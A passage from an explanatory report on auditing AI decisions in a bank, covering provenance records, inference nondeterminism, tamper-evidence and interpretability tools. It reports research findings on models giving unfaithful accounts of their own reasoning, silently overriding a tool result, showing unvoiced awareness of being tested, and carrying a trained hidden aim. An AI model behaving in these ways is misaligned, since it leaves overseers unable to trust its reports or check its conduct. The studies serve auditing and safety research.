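| Activity | Model invocation | The call that produced the summary |
| Entity | Prompt and response | The instruction with the file, and the six sentences |
| Entity | Model, with its name, provider and settings | Version 2.3 at a given temperature |
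| Entity | Data from the field of work, including the agent's decisions | The recommendation to close |

Souza and colleagues designed the model around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. After each layer, a physics simulation scores the options for the next one, and an agent that calls GPT-4o picks one. Each decision is an input to the next, so one mistake can affect all the layers above it.

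A bank's alerts can depend on each other in the same way. Suppose the sender search matches companies by name and mistakes two new companies for old customers with similar names, so the summary's claim that all nine senders have paid before is false. An investigator who discovers this a year later starts at the officer's decision and follows the graph backward through the review, the summary, the model invocation, the prompt and the search result, comparing the input and output at each step. She finds that the model accurately summarized the search result but that the search result disagrees with the payments table, so the error arose in the search tool.

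The investigator then traces the effects of the faulty result. It led to the summary, which led the bank to close the alert. The software will add the case notes from that closed alert to the file when the customer's next alert arises. The March summary mentioned an earlier alert that the bank had closed without a report, so a false match could make the next alert look safer than it is. She can also find every other alert for which the same version of the search tool ran.

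She can follow the route in the graph, but she has to make the comparisons herself. Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They demonstrate queries on a workflow that imitates the printing process but don't measure how often a trace leads to the true cause. Their first implementation also stores only an agent's identifier and name, although the model has a place for tool versions. Without those versions, the investigator couldn't identify the other affected alerts.

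Souza and colleagues give an example query for retrieving the reasoning behind a decision. It returns the scores, the simulation's result and the model's response, but they describe no check on that response. In the bank example, the log would contain the sentence "The pattern fits seasonal trade" whether or not seasonal trade affected the recommendation. The stored sentence is good evidence of what the model wrote, but it is no better than any other self-explanation as evidence of why the model made the recommendation.

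### What a run record must hold

A record that one step followed another doesn't explain why the system took that step instead of an alternative, as Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, points out. When a model's output determines the next step, he argues, the record may also need the model's version, its exact input, the state of any preprocessing, the settings, any estimate of confidence, the decision rule and the action that followed. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, a study of repeatability in financial tasks, also log software versions and the version of the document collection. For the March alert, a complete run record would hold:

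- the instruction and the file exactly as the model received them, after any shortening or reformatting
- the retrieved passages in their original order, with the version of the collection
- every request to a tool and the tool's full response
- the model's name and version, and a digital fingerprint of its weights if the bank has them
- the sampling settings, including the temperature and the seed (the number that starts the random generator)
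- the versions of the software that ran the model, and the type and number of processors
- any rule that acted on the output, such as the 0.50 threshold for investigation
- the complete output, the officer's action and the times of both

Some teams instead keep a container, a package of software that runs the same way on different computers. A container doesn't identify the weights, data, seed or hardware, so Alnasir treats it as only one layer of what is needed to repeat a run. Repeating a run doesn't require activations, which are stored for a different purpose.

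Tool responses are easy to overlook. If the auditor reruns the agent a year later against the live customer database, "the last fourteen months of transactions" will mean different months. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes live tools from frozen responses for agents that look up customers and decide whether to escalate an alert. It also compares repeated runs by their decision, the set of tools they called and the order of the calls. Two runs may both recommend "close" although only one checked the senders. In trials of 12 configurations on synthetic workflows, the choice of comparison changed how repeatable the same runs appeared.

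The way a record is organised also affects whether an auditor can use it. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested 44 run records from AI agents that develop trading strategies. A language model acted as auditor and had to find requested pieces of evidence within a fixed number of lookups. When the records were organised by stage, with links between the items, it found all the evidence and could replay all 44 decisions. It found 43.2% of the evidence when the same items were in no particular order, and 27.6% when it had only the final items. It couldn't replay any decisions in either case. A replay counted only if it met several conditions at once, which helps to explain the zeros, and a human with unlimited lookups might have done better. The replays also reused the stored proposal of the model that judged each strategy, so they showed that the later steps followed from that proposal but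 not whether the model would make the same proposal again.

### Why a hosted model may return a different text

The bank may keep everything on the list and still get different text when it sends the same prompt to the same hosted model. This can happen even at temperature zero, the setting at which the software always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of this variation to rounding and to the number of other customers using the server.

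Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model adds long series of numbers at every step, and although it keeps more digits, the order can still change the results.

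A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The best way to divide the additions among its processors depends on the batch size, so the software may add the same numbers in a different order when the server is busy. Identical batches give identical results, but a customer can't control who else is using the server, so the variation looks random to her. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) concludes that seeds address randomness in sampling, while differences in arithmetic call for "batch-invariant" software, which adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

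In the earlier example, the network gave 0.82 to "close" and 0.15 to "escalate", a gap too large for rounding error to reverse. But if two candidates for a word in the third sentence have probabilities of 0.3701 and 0.3700, rounding can swap them. The model then continues from a different third sentence, which may change its recommendation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found this effect especially in models that write long reasoning traces. The number and version of the processors also affected the results, and users often can't control either.

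Khatchadourian and Franco cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a model with 235 billion parameters, given the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. In their own study, they ran five models 16 times per condition on tasks such as answering questions about banks' annual filings. At temperature zero, two small models, Granite-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, returned the same text every time. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B produced matching text in 2 of 16 runs (12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5% to 36.0%).

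Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should prefer small models for regulated tasks, but their evidence is thin. The samples are small, both researchers work at IBM, which makes Granite, and the measure counts a single changed comma as a different output. Consistent outputs can also be wrong, since a model can repeat the same mistake 16 times. If the serving software causes outputs to vary, as Thinking Machines Lab argues, the size of the model may matter less than how the provider runs it.

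A bank that runs its own model can remove most of this variation, but processing will be slower. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes batch-invariant software that slowed processing by 34.35% on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. The software also accepts a seed for each request, which makes runs at higher temperatures repeatable too. Customers of a hosted model depend on the provider to offer this and to keep the old version available, so the stored output is their only reliable copy of what the officer read.

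### Showing that nobody altered the record

A year later, the auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the record. The simplest protection is a hash, a short string that a program computes from the whole record. With a common function such as SHA-256, changing €9,400 to €940 produces an entirely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second record with the same hash. But an employee who can edit the record can also compute a new hash and replace the old one, so the hash helps only if a copy is kept where she can't change it.

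A keyed code mixes a secret key into the calculation, so the employee would need the key to produce a valid code for her altered version. But anyone who checks the code needs the same key, and so could also have forged the record. The bank can therefore use keyed codes to satisfy itself but not to convince a supervisor who suspects the bank. With a digital signature, the bank signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key that cannot create signatures.

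The holder of the private key can still change a record and sign it again. To guard against this, the bank can send each day's hashes to an outside timestamping service, which confirms that the records existed in that form on that date. The bank can also include the previous record's hash in each record, so that deleting a record from the middle of the series breaks the chain.

All of these methods compare the record with an earlier version of itself, so they can't detect errors that were there from the start. If the sender search returned a false match at 9.14 and the software signed the result at 9.15, the signature will still be valid. The methods also can't detect a time taken from a wrong clock or a misleading self-explanation. PROV can attach a source to the record itself. A named set of PROV statements, called a bundle, is also an entity, so another statement can attribute it to the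 bank's logging software. An auditor can then consider how far she trusts that software, but the attribution must also have been recorded correctly.

### Watermarks, credentials and training data

Suppliers sometimes use "provenance" to mean that their product marks its texts as AI-generated, or that it can trace the model's knowledge to its training data. Neither is a run record, and the vocabulary in research doesn't resolve the ambiguity. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, defines "traceability" as the ability to link source data to outputs, but also counts watermarking among the approaches to it.

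A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In 2023, *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, set out a method that works during sampling. Before each token, the software uses the preceding token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" and a "red" list, and it slightly raises the probability of the green tokens. A detector with the key rebuilds the lists and counts. If half the vocabulary is green each time, an ordinary text of 100 tokens will contain about 50 green ones. The detector's score is:

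z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

G is the number of green tokens and T is the total number of tokens. With 65 green tokens out of 100, z is 15 / 5 = 3, and fewer than 2 in 1,000 ordinary texts would reach that count by chance. That may be convincing for one document, but a bank that screened 10,000 notes written by its staff would get about 18 false alarms. Rewording weakens the pattern, and it is hard to embed in passages that leave little choice of words, such as account numbers and standard disclaimers. A negative result may only mean that the model's provider doesn't use this watermark.

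A content credential is a signed statement attached to a file, and it can record that an AI system generated the content. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for these credentials. The statement contains a hash of the content, so later changes can be detected. But copying six sentences into a case-management system usually removes the credential, and a text without one could have come from any source. The signature establishes who made the statement, with the same limits as any other signature. A credential can also list editing steps, so it overlaps with a run record, but it need not include the prompt, the retrieved passages or the officer's approval.

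Neither method would tell the auditor anything new about the March summary, because she already knows that a model wrote it. She needs the run record to find out which file and instruction the model used and who gave approval.

The model's general idea that garden furniture sells in spring presumably came from its training data, and no run record will contain the source. Hohensinner and colleagues explain that a model's weights don't link back to the training data by default. Large developers also keep the origins of their data secret, and the quantities are enormous. FineWeb, one public collection of web text, contains up to 15 trillion tokens.

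Where the training data is open, researchers can search it for word-for-word matches with an output. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace in 2025 to do this for its own models. A match proves that the phrase was in the training data, but not that the document caused the output, since the model might have written a common phrase without it. Influence functions estimate how the probability of an output would change if a given training document had counted for more or less. Checking such an estimate properly would require retraining the model without the document, which is far too expensive for a large model, so most estimates rest on approximations. Outside users of a closed commercial model can use neither method.

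### Citations in source summaries

Many source summaries cite documents for their sentences. Suppose a longer version of the March summary contained the sentence "Garden-furniture wholesalers usually receive more payments in spring" and cited page 12 of the bank's guidance. The officer can read page 12 to check whether it supports the sentence, but this won't show her whether the model used that page to write the sentence. The model may have written it from its training and then cited the passage that fitted best.

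A 2025 study in *Nature Communications* by Kevin Wu and colleagues found that when GPT-4o answered medical questions using web search, the sources it cited didn't support about 30% of its individual statements. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), by Wallat and colleagues, reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model hadn't relied on the document it cited. The studies used different tasks and tested models that suppliers have since replaced, so neither percentage is the error rate of a product that a bank would buy today.

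Automated checks often don't measure whether information affected the output. Khatchadourian and Franco require that the same citations appear in every run, so a model that cited the same irrelevant document in each of 16 runs would pass. *Replayable Financial Agents* tests whether the information available during a run supports the statements in the output, but that information may have had no effect on them.

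To test whether the model used a passage, an analyst has to change the passage. If she replaces "spring" with "autumn" on page 12 and the summary then mentions autumn, the model was using the passage. Deleting the passage is less informative, because the sentence may remain if another document in the prompt contains the same fact. Either way she should repeat the run many times, as with any counterfactual test. For the decision on the alert, whether page 12 supports a sentence matters more than whether the model used the page, because a supported sentence is usable even if the model never relied on that page. Whether the model used the passage matters when the bank wants to know if changing its guidance will change the summaries.

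### Explanations generated from provenance records

Provenance records are hard to read, and a customer who has just been refused a loan won't work through one. In *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020) turned PROV records into plain sentences. They worked with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, and built a demonstrator around a fictitious lender. A model estimates the probability that an applicant will fail to repay. The system rejects the application if the probability is above 50% and approves it if the probability is below 20%. A simulated loan officer decides the cases in between.

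Each type of explanation has a query, which extracts the relevant part of the PROV graph, and a template, whose blanks the software fills with the result. An applicant who asks whether a machine alone made the decision might learn that a particular credit officer reviewed the automated recommendation and relied on the application, a credit reference and a credit score. In a later paper, *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) explain that they prefer templates to generative AI because explanations required by law must not mislead, and a generative model may produce untrue statements. They say development can take as little as two hours per sentence. Their *Provenance-based Explanations for Automated Decisions* website now also covers credit cards and school places.

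Huynh and colleagues worked with the regulator's experts to identify thirteen types of explanation that matter under European data protection law, and the demonstrator supports eight. It can show which data the lender used or excluded, where the data came from, how recent it was and who was responsible for a step. The three types that concern fairness and bias are missing because experts don't agree on how to define them. The other two, on how the lender set its procedures and how often it checks them, would need records of human work outside the software.

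In the paper's worked example, the model put the risk of non-repayment at about 35% and recommended approval, but the simulated officer rejected the application. The record shows that the two disagreed, what the officer had in front of him and which review policy applied, but not why he disagreed. Huynh and colleagues ask how one could tell from such a record whether a human review was meaningful, and the same question applies to the two-minute review in the bank.

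The model is equally opaque. The graph shows it as a single activity that takes in data and produces a recommendation, and Huynh and colleagues call it a black box. They describe their lists of used data as "syntactic usage", meaning that the data entered the system but may not have affected the result. One set of explanations on the demonstrator's website lists the applicant's job title and address under both the data considered and the data excluded, presumably because the whole application form entered the system and a later step dropped some fields.

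To find out what influenced the result, Huynh and colleagues suggest calculating each input's contribution, for example with Shapley values. The website also lets an applicant change the home-ownership field and run the application again to see whether the result changes. The record makes this new run possible but doesn't contain it.

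## What can be learned from the model's internal computation

A run record shows the model as a single step between the prompt and the summary. To look inside that step, researchers start with the activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs. They break these down into patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts and trace how the patterns affect one another. The resulting account of the mechanism is a hypothesis until they test it by altering some of the patterns and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

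### Features and sparse autoencoders

At any one point in a large model, an activation is a list of thousands of numbers, computed by units called neurons. Models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts such as seasonal trade and payments just under a limit don't each have their own number. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model instead spreads each concept across many neurons, and that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

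A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that undoes some of this mixing. It describes each activation as a combination of a few "features", which are patterns it has learnt from a large number of activations. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, give a standard version. An encoder turns the activation x into a list of feature strengths h, and a decoder uses them to build an approximate copy, x′:

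h = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x′ = W_dec h

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of W_dec is the pattern that one feature contributes to the copy. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x′‖² + α‖h‖₁

The term ‖x − x′‖² is the squared error of the copy. The term α‖h‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths times a constant, α, and it penalizes using many features at once.

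Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can copy the activation perfectly by using (1, 0) at strength 3 and (0, 1) at strength 4, or by using (0.6, 0.8) alone at strength 5. With α = 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the two-feature version and 0.5 for the one-feature version, so training favours the single feature. Lowering its strength from 5 to 4.95 makes the copy slightly inaccurate but reduces the total loss to 0.4975, so training favours that too. The loss doesn't measure whether a person can interpret a feature, although many features turn out to be interpretable.

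An AI model labels each feature afterwards by reading the texts on which the feature is strongest and writing a description such as "references to London". A label can fit those texts and still mislead. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) warns that a feature may seem to represent a concept but fail to respond in some cases where it is present. If a feature labelled "seasonal trade" stayed at zero while a model read the wholesaler's file, that alone wouldn't prove that the model had ignored the season.

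### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show how they led to the output. Ameisen and colleagues connect them in an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and their effects on each other. To build it, they train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the output of a layer of neurons from its input. Replacing the neurons with the transcoder's features gives them a "replacement model" whose parts are easier to interpret. The largest replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

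The effect of a feature s on a later feature t is:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the strength of s on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection from s to t. The effects on t add up, and t becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the method with an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". In a version with invented numbers, a "Texas" feature with a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 would add 2.0 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", and a "say a capital" feature with a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.4 would add 1.2. If the threshold were 2.5, the "Austin" feature would need both to become active. The real graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, as well as a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

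The replacement model only approximates the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement for an 18-layer model on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The two models agreed on the most likely next token in 50% of cases. To study a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the replacement's values match the original's exactly, but nobody can interpret these terms. They also hold the attention patterns fixed. Attention is the part of a model that moves information from one token to another. A graph can therefore show that information about the nine senders reached the word "seasonal", but not why the model moved it there.

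Size is another obstacle, because even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Software removes the least important parts, which typically cuts the number of features tenfold and the amount of behaviour explained by a fifth. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections often remain, and the researchers group them by hand. Each graph covers one output token, whereas the March summary has about a hundred. The file behind the summary is also far longer than any of these prompts. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

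### Testing a graph by intervention

The graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to test it on the original. They suppress or strengthen a group of features while the original model processes the prompt, then compare the result with the graph's prediction. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, Claude 3.5 Haiku named other state capitals. It answered "Sacramento" when they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland. If the "Texas" features were only correlated with the answer "Austin", there would be no reason to expect "Sacramento" after the replacement. The researchers had labelled and grouped the features before they measured any effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

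Some results that appear to confirm the graph are weaker evidence, because the technique holds part of the network at fixed values and the effects there necessarily agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output.

Their medical example is closest to the compliance officer's situation. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which further symptom a doctor should check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word did not appear in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would point to a gallbladder problem. This is good evidence that an unstated diagnosis affected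 the recommendation. In a similar case about a tired, breathless man, the model suggested asking about chest pain. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the choice depended on how well that symptom would distinguish between the possible diagnoses.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using several paths at the same time, rather than adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as children learn to do. On one path, features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On a parallel path, a feature for numbers ending in 6 and another for numbers ending in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. A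 further path estimates the size of the sum with intermediate precision. Combining the estimate near 92 with the final digit 5 gives 95.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1", and added the tens. They drew a new graph for this conversation and found the same paths as before, so the model had described a method it had apparently not used. Their explanation is that the model learnt to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training data, but learnt to add because training adjusted its weights until its answers improved.

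The interventions support the division into paths. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the whole last-digit path weakened, while the estimate of the sum's size stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones column. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should make it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the table entry for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five, as one would expect if only the estimate of the sum's size remained.

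The same table entry also works outside arithmetic exercises. Lindsey and colleagues found it active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9, and adding 36 gives a publication year ending in 5. Replacing the entry with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. The entry was also active when the model processed a table of monthly costs, where adding a constant amount gave the next figure.

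### Activations decoded into text

Graphs of features take an expert a long time to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method in May 2026 that produces ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives one activation, with none of the text it came from, and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both begin as copies of the model under study, and training minimises the average reconstruction error:

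L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

In this formula, h is the original activation, z is the verbaliser's description of it, and AR(z) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from z. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training reinforces those that lead to a better reconstruction.

The researchers measure quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

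A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the remaining error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average. The score measures how much of the activation the reconstructor recovers from the description, not whether the description is true.

The loss does not require readable text either. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while their scores rose. The researchers therefore start by training both modules on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They say this prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. Decoded text may sound like a train of thought partly because the modules learned that style from Claude's summaries.

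They also checked for a hidden code between the two modules by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. If the descriptions carried information in their exact wording or order, these changes should have ruined the reconstruction, but they lowered the score only slightly.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the decoded texts referred to Russian at points in the prompt before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue. This led the researchers to suspect that somebody had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

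In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The decoded texts suggested that it had worked out the answer before it called the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this account. A bank could have a similar problem, and its run record would show that the tool's response and the model's answer differed, but it couldn't explain why the model reported its own figure.

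The researchers also looked for signs that the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of runs of a coding test for destructive behaviour, although the model never voiced suspicion in that test. The rate was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and less than 1% in conversations with real users. These numbers are useful for comparisons but not as absolute rates. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if even one description mentioned a test. In a scenario that tempted the model to blackmail someone, this procedure found less awareness than the model had openly expressed.

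In a harder test, an AI auditor tried to discover a hidden aim that other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue. The auditor had no access to the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. This is a large relative improvement, but the auditor still failed in most attempts. The target, auditor and grader were all Claude models, although two of the study's researchers graded 22 reports by hand to calibrate the grader.

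### False statements in decoded texts

Decoded text is itself written by an AI and can be wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a specific source that was not in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of the general theme were correct more often than names or quotations, and that statements were more likely to be true if they recurred over several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false statements stayed roughly level during training, even though reconstruction improved.

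Suppose the bank could decode an activation from the March run into text that described "a Danish furniture importer" and "suspicion of split payments, probably harmless". The officer could see from the file that the customer isn't Danish, but she would have no record to check whether the model had represented a suspicion. The researchers measured only errors about the input text because they had nothing to compare statements about the model's internal state with.

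Researchers can test some of these statements by editing the description, having the reconstructor turn the original and edited versions into activations, and adding the difference to the model's own activation. Claude Opus 4.6 ended a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit", and a description decoded at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. When the researchers changed rabbits to mice and carrots to cheese in the description and added the resulting difference, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the model's activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect.

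In another experiment, the instructions offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the decoded description made odd answers more common, and did so more effectively than a random change to the activation. The edit did not involve the word "odd", which suggests that the description captured something the model used to choose its answer. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

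Even a correct description covers only one activation at one point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser is a black box that might infer things the activation doesn't contain, and that it can't reveal the algorithm a model implements. The method also takes a lot of computation. Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Describing each activation then takes about 500 tokens, so decoding a whole text is impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens. A file with fourteen months of transactions could easily exceed that, and the bank would then have to choose in advance which parts to decode.

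### Experiments on financial text

Tatsat and Shater are quantitative analysts at Barclays, but they wrote their 2025 paper in their own names, not for the bank. They believed it was the first to apply mechanistic interpretability to finance. They worked with GPT-2 and Google's Gemma models, all of which anyone can download, and used sparse autoencoders that Google had already trained for Gemma.

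Tatsat and Shater's largest reported effect was on how Gemma-2B classified sentences about companies' finances. People had sorted the sentences into five categories, from very positive to very negative, according to what each implied about a company's financial health or ability to repay debt. Strengthening a feature related to credit risk raised the number of "very positive" sentences that the model classified correctly from 654 to 953. Most of the gain came from sentences it had previously called "somewhat positive".

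The feature clearly affected the output, but the experiment doesn't establish that strengthening it made the model better at assessing credit risk. The prompt asked only for the sentiment of each sentence, while the human labels reflected a company's ability to pay its debts. Strengthening the feature may have made up for the prompt not mentioning credit risk. Testing this would require two more comparisons, one with a prompt that mentions credit risk and one with the effect of strengthening an unrelated feature. Tatsat and Shater report only a comparison with the unaltered model.

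They examined how GPT-2's prediction develops from layer to layer by applying the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. After the words "With good earnings the stock price of company will likely", the early layers favoured "fall" over "rise" and the later ones favoured "rise". They also swapped activations between correct and altered versions of eight financial statements and found that parts of layers 8 and 10 contributed most to the correct answers. The altered sentence they print says that the share price falls despite growing revenue. It differs from the correct version only in the answer, so the swap may reveal more about the words "increase" and "decrease" than about how the model handles revenue.

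The experiment on bias in lending is the most relevant to compliance but has the weakest evidence. Tatsat and Shater wrote a few test sentences, identified features that responded to biased language, and calculated those features' share of all feature activation in each sentence. The system flagged three sentences, about single mothers, female entrepreneurs and the supposed reliability of men, which scored between 0.36 and 0.41. Two neutral sentences scored 0.25 and 0.28. Five invented sentences can't establish an error rate. The method also detects wording, whereas a lender needs to know whether an applicant's sex changed the decision. A lender can test that directly, without access to activations, by changing the applicant's sex in the application and running it again, as in the test with religious affiliation.

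They also proposed a safeguard against invented facts. If finance-related features account for less than 20% of the activation in an answer, the system searches a collection of official documents and answers again. They demonstrate it with one question about a US Securities and Exchange Commission filing deadline. The new answer was more detailed and cited a rule, but the original had already given the general deadline of four business days. A false statement about finance might also activate finance features strongly, and then the system wouldn't search. Separately, they predicted share prices from headlines with a decision tree built on features, but they don't state its accuracy in the text.

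These experiments show that the tools can be applied to financial language and can change a small model's output, but they aren't evidence that a bank's system is fair, accurate or compliant. GPT-2 and Gemma-2B are far smaller than the models that write case summaries today, and a feature found in one model may not exist in another. Tatsat and Shater note the lack of benchmarks with known answers, and that locating an important part of a network doesn't always clarify how a factor such as a credit score affected the decision.

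### Findings that arise by chance

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found areas of its brain that appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this case to warn that similar artefacts occur in research on AI models. In the paper's demonstration, an untrained language model with random weights processed 300 film reviews, and some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive.

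Part of the problem is that analysts test many activations at once. An analyst who tests 400 at the usual 5% threshold should expect about 20 to pass by chance, and a standard statistical correction would remove most of these. The correction doesn't help when an effect is real but has nothing to do with learning. Random networks still turn different words into different numbers, so a classifier trained on those numbers can pick up real differences between texts. The paper also cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in randomly initialised models.

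The proposed remedy is to repeat the analysis on a network with the same design but random weights, and to believe a finding only if it is clearly stronger in the trained model. For classifiers trained on activations, this comparison removed some false discoveries and greatly reduced other effects. Researchers can also randomise one part of the network or use a partly trained version, depending on which alternative explanation they want to rule out.

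Interventions partly answer the objection. Chance alone probably wouldn't make a model answer "Sacramento" after someone inserted features for California. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that some causal methods have also produced explanations for random networks. An intervention is more convincing if the researchers predicted a specific effect beforehand and compared the result with that of a random change. The NLA experiment on rewards included such a comparison. The lending experiment would need at least a comparison with randomly chosen features before anyone relied on its scores.

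### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

Other researchers have described addition differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and concluded that they represent numbers on a helix and add by manipulating it, somewhat like turning the hand of a clock. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a model that represents numbers on several circles, each recording only the remainder after division by a particular number. The sum 6 + 8 leaves remainders of 0, 4 and 4 when divided by 2, 5 and 10. Because 4 and 24 leave the same remainders as 14, the model needs more information to determine the tens digit.

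The accounts may be compatible, because the last digit that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes is also a remainder, after division by 10. The researchers studied different models with different tools, so the models may use different mechanisms, or the researchers may have described the same mechanism differently.

Even for a single model, the data may fit several explanations. Suppose a model recommends closing the March alert through two separate paths, one based on seasonal trade and the other on the familiar senders, and either would be enough. A researcher who suppresses the features for only one path will see the same recommendation and may wrongly conclude that those features played no part. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions, which here would mean suppressing each path alone and then both together. Without interventions,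 many explanations match the observed inputs and outputs equally well, which the paper calls underspecification, and a researcher has to restrict the kinds of explanation she will accept.

How serious this is depends on what one expects from a mechanistic explanation. A scientific realist wants the one algorithm that the network really implements, so two incompatible explanations that fit equally well are a failure. A pragmatist treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network and asks whether it predicts the results of the interventions that matter for some purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic view and recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. By this standard, the account of how the model computes 36 + 59 does well at identifying which path handles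 the last digit, but less well at predicting what number the model will return when the final 9 is suppressed.

The pragmatic view suits a bank, which does not need the model's one true algorithm, but the bank has to specify what it wants to predict. An explanation that predicts the effect of suppressing a feature may be useless for predicting what the model will recommend for the next customer.

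### Checking somebody else's analysis

A reader who wants to check a published mechanism has to examine many small decisions. Activation patching, a common form of intervention, is an example. The researcher takes an activation from a run that gave the expected answer, inserts it into a run on an altered prompt and measures how much of the expected behaviour returns. Lan and colleagues write the effect of a component k as:

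Δ(k) = F(altered run with k restored) − F(altered run)

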